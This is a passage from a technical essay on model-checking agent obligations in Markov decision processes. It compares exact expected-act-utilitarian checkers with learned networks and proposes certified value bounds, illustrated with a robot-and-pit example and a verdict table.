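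Random errors don't cancel out either, because the quality of an action includes a maximum over later choices. After *K₁*, the agent chooses between *K₃*, worth 7.0, and *K₄*, worth 6.8. Suppose each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.6 too high or 0.6 too low. The larger estimate is then 7.6 half of the time, 7.4 a quarter of the time and 6.4 a quarter of the time. Its average is 7.25, although the true maximum is 7.0 and neither estimate is biased. *K₁* appears better than *K₂* in half of the cases.

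### New facts and new options

One argument Farjami and colleagues use concerns a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Respect for the patient's autonomy is a reason not to treat. But a high fever has left the patient severely confused, so the refusal is not autonomous. Respect for autonomy no longer counts against treatment, and the doctor ought to give it. If the doctor then learned that the patient had signed the same refusal while healthy, the reason not to treat would presumably apply again.

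Adding runs to a system can change an LTL verdict from "satisfied" to "violated" but never the reverse, whereas adding actions can either remove an obligation or create one. If the agent with *K₁* and *K₂* gains a third action with quality 8 that does not guarantee *B*, it loses its obligation to ensure *B*. If it then gains a fourth action with quality 9 that guarantees *B*, it has the obligation again. A checker therefore cannot give a final verdict in either direction until it has considered every available action, unless it has a bound on the quality of the actions it has not considered.

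A run that violates an LTL formula is a counterexample whatever else the system can do. But to show that an agent has no obligation to ensure *A*, someone has to name an action that doesn't guarantee *A* and prove that no other action is better. A network that outputs a run, like the Transformer that solves LTL formulas, would supply only part of the evidence needed.

### Does undecidability rule out a checker?

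In a survey, Shea-Blymyer reports that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for stit formulas about two or more agents, even without temporal operators. With one agent, the problem can be decided in nondeterministic exponential time. Shea-Blymyer takes the undecidability result from a 2008 paper by Herzig and Schwarzentruber on individual and group agency, and it may apply only to logics with operators for what groups bring about.

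Whatever its exact scope, the result doesn't rule out model checking. A formula is satisfiable if at least one model makes it true, and there are infinitely many models to consider. Model checking involves only one given model. If that model is finite, a program can list its moments, histories and actions and evaluate the formula from its smallest parts upwards in a finite number of steps. For [α cstit: *A*], the program finds the histories in which *A* holds and tests whether they include every history in the agent's action.

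First-order logic shows the same contrast. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is satisfiable, but databases evaluate such formulas on finite tables whenever they answer queries. An MDP's tree of histories is infinite, but the exact EAU checker works on the finite MDP without building the tree.

Undecidability would make it harder to train a network to check whether norms for several agents are consistent, as LTLfNet does for temporal formulas. If the result applies to the chosen logic, no algorithm could label every example. The training data would have to come from formulas constructed to be consistent or contradictory, which may be easier than those that engineers write. Having several agents also slows ordinary model checking, because ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions at every step.

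### Imitating an exact checker

These obstacles suggest three possible designs. They are suggestions without experiments behind them, although the traffic study tests an important part of the second.

An engineer could train a network on the verdicts of the exact EAU checker, much as Mukherjee and Yin trained OCTAL on LTL. Each example would pair a formula with an MDP, represented as a graph with its probabilities and rewards. The labels would be fairly quick to produce. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their checker on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each obligation with a reported time took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. At that rate, 20,000 labels would take about five or six days, and smaller models should take much less time.

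The checker would first need to compute the lowest probability over all optimal policies. It currently assumes there is only one optimal policy, and picks one if there are several. If *K₁* and *K₂* tied, it would report an obligation to ensure *A* or an obligation to ensure *B*, depending on which policy it picked, although by the definition the agent would have neither obligation.

The training data would also need pairs of MDPs that differ in a single reward and have opposite labels, such as the robot with and without a penalty for the pit. Otherwise the network could reach high accuracy by checking the formula and ignoring the rewards. Test results should be reported separately for small and large value gaps, since a random set of MDPs may contain few close decisions.

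Close decisions also need many rounds of computation. The exact checker finds the optimal policy by value iteration, which updates each state's value from those of its successors. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. If the values start with an error of 10 and must be accurate to 0.02, about 30 rounds are enough with a discount factor of 0.8, but a factor of 0.99 can require more than 600. A graph network with three layers, like OCTAL's, could not carry out that many rounds, so it would have to learn a shortcut. A recurrent network that repeats one layer would suit the problem better.

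Even an accurate network of this kind would give only a verdict, and it would save at most 25 seconds on models like the cart model. It would also lack labels for models too large for the exact checker, as OCTAL does.

### Learning which actions are optimal

The method in the traffic experiment could be extended to EAU. If the acceptable worlds are the histories that remain possible under optimal actions, an EAU obligation fits the definition of obligation in standard deontic logic. Seriality then holds because, among finitely many actions, at least one is always optimal. A network could therefore learn which actions are optimal in each state, and an exact procedure could evaluate the formula on the network's output.

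The network could make two kinds of mistake, with opposite effects:

- If it leaves out an optimal action, the formula has to hold in fewer histories, so the agent may appear to have obligations that it doesn't have.
- If it includes an action that is not optimal, the formula has to hold in more histories, so real obligations may disappear.

Lowering the threshold at which an action counts as optimal would produce fewer invented obligations but hide more real ones. Whether this is safer depends on how the checker is used. An invented obligation makes it seem that the reward already leads to safe behaviour when it does not, while a hidden one can cause a reviewer to overlook a policy that violates its duty.

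The learned table would apply to only one reward and one set of actions, so changing either would require new training. If the data came from a single optimal agent, the table would probably also omit equally good actions that this agent never takes. Sulc's method also needs a table entry for every pair of states. With 50,000 states, that would be 2.5 billion entries, although most pairs have no transition between them and a program could skip those.

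### Certifying the values

In both designs above, a wrong verdict can go unnoticed. A certificate could avoid this, because a network would only propose bounds on the values and an exact procedure would check them. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*. The network proposes an upper bound *U*, a lower bound *L* and a policy π. The bounds are valid if the rewards and the proposed bounds are finite, γ is below 1 and every state meets these conditions:

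- *U*(*s*) ≥ *R*(*s*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *U*(*s′*) for every action *a*.
- *L*(*s*) ≤ *R*(*s*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) *L*(*s′*).

Applying either condition repeatedly moves any error in the bound further into the future, where the discount factor shrinks it towards zero. *U* is therefore never below the best achievable value, and *L* is never above it. Like the conditions for ranking functions, both conditions concern only one step at a time.

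The next step is to remove every action *a* whose upper bound, *R*(*s*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *U*(*s′*), is less than *L*(*s*), because such an action cannot be optimal. All optimal actions remain, perhaps with some others. An exact PCTL tool then computes the lowest and highest probability of the required event over all policies that use only the remaining actions. If the lowest probability meets the threshold, every optimal policy meets it and the obligation holds. If the highest probability is too low, the obligation does not hold. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

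The table applies this to the robot, which has the obligation if every optimal policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.95.

| Reward for the pit | Proposed *L* at the fork | Proposed *U* at the fork | Ways left | Probability of reaching the goal safely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.74 | 6.80 | long | 0.968 | obligation holds |
| −6 | 6.70 | 6.80 | both | 0.9 to 0.968 | unknown |
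| 0 | 7.10 | 7.25 | short | 0.9 | no obligation |

In the first row, the short way is worth at most 6.72, which is less than 6.74, so it cannot be optimal. In the second row, the lower bound of 6.70 is valid but too loose to exclude the short way. The small gap between the two values is still a problem, but a network that isn't accurate enough now produces "unknown" instead of a wrong verdict.

If two actions tie exactly and only one of them leads to the required probability, the agent has no obligation, but the method returns "unknown" however tight the bounds become. Proving the tie requires exact values. For a finite MDP of moderate size, value iteration can compute the values to high precision without a network, so learned bounds would be useful mainly for very large or continuous systems.

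A continuous system would need two proofs, one for the value bounds and one for the probability. The probability proof could use a certificate like the reach-avoid supermartingale, but it would have to cover every action that remains after the first proof, not just one policy. If the value bounds were checked on a grid, the grid would have to be finer wherever two actions have nearly equal values. Published certificates with a full proof exist only for systems with up to about five variables, so a first test of this design would have to use a small system.
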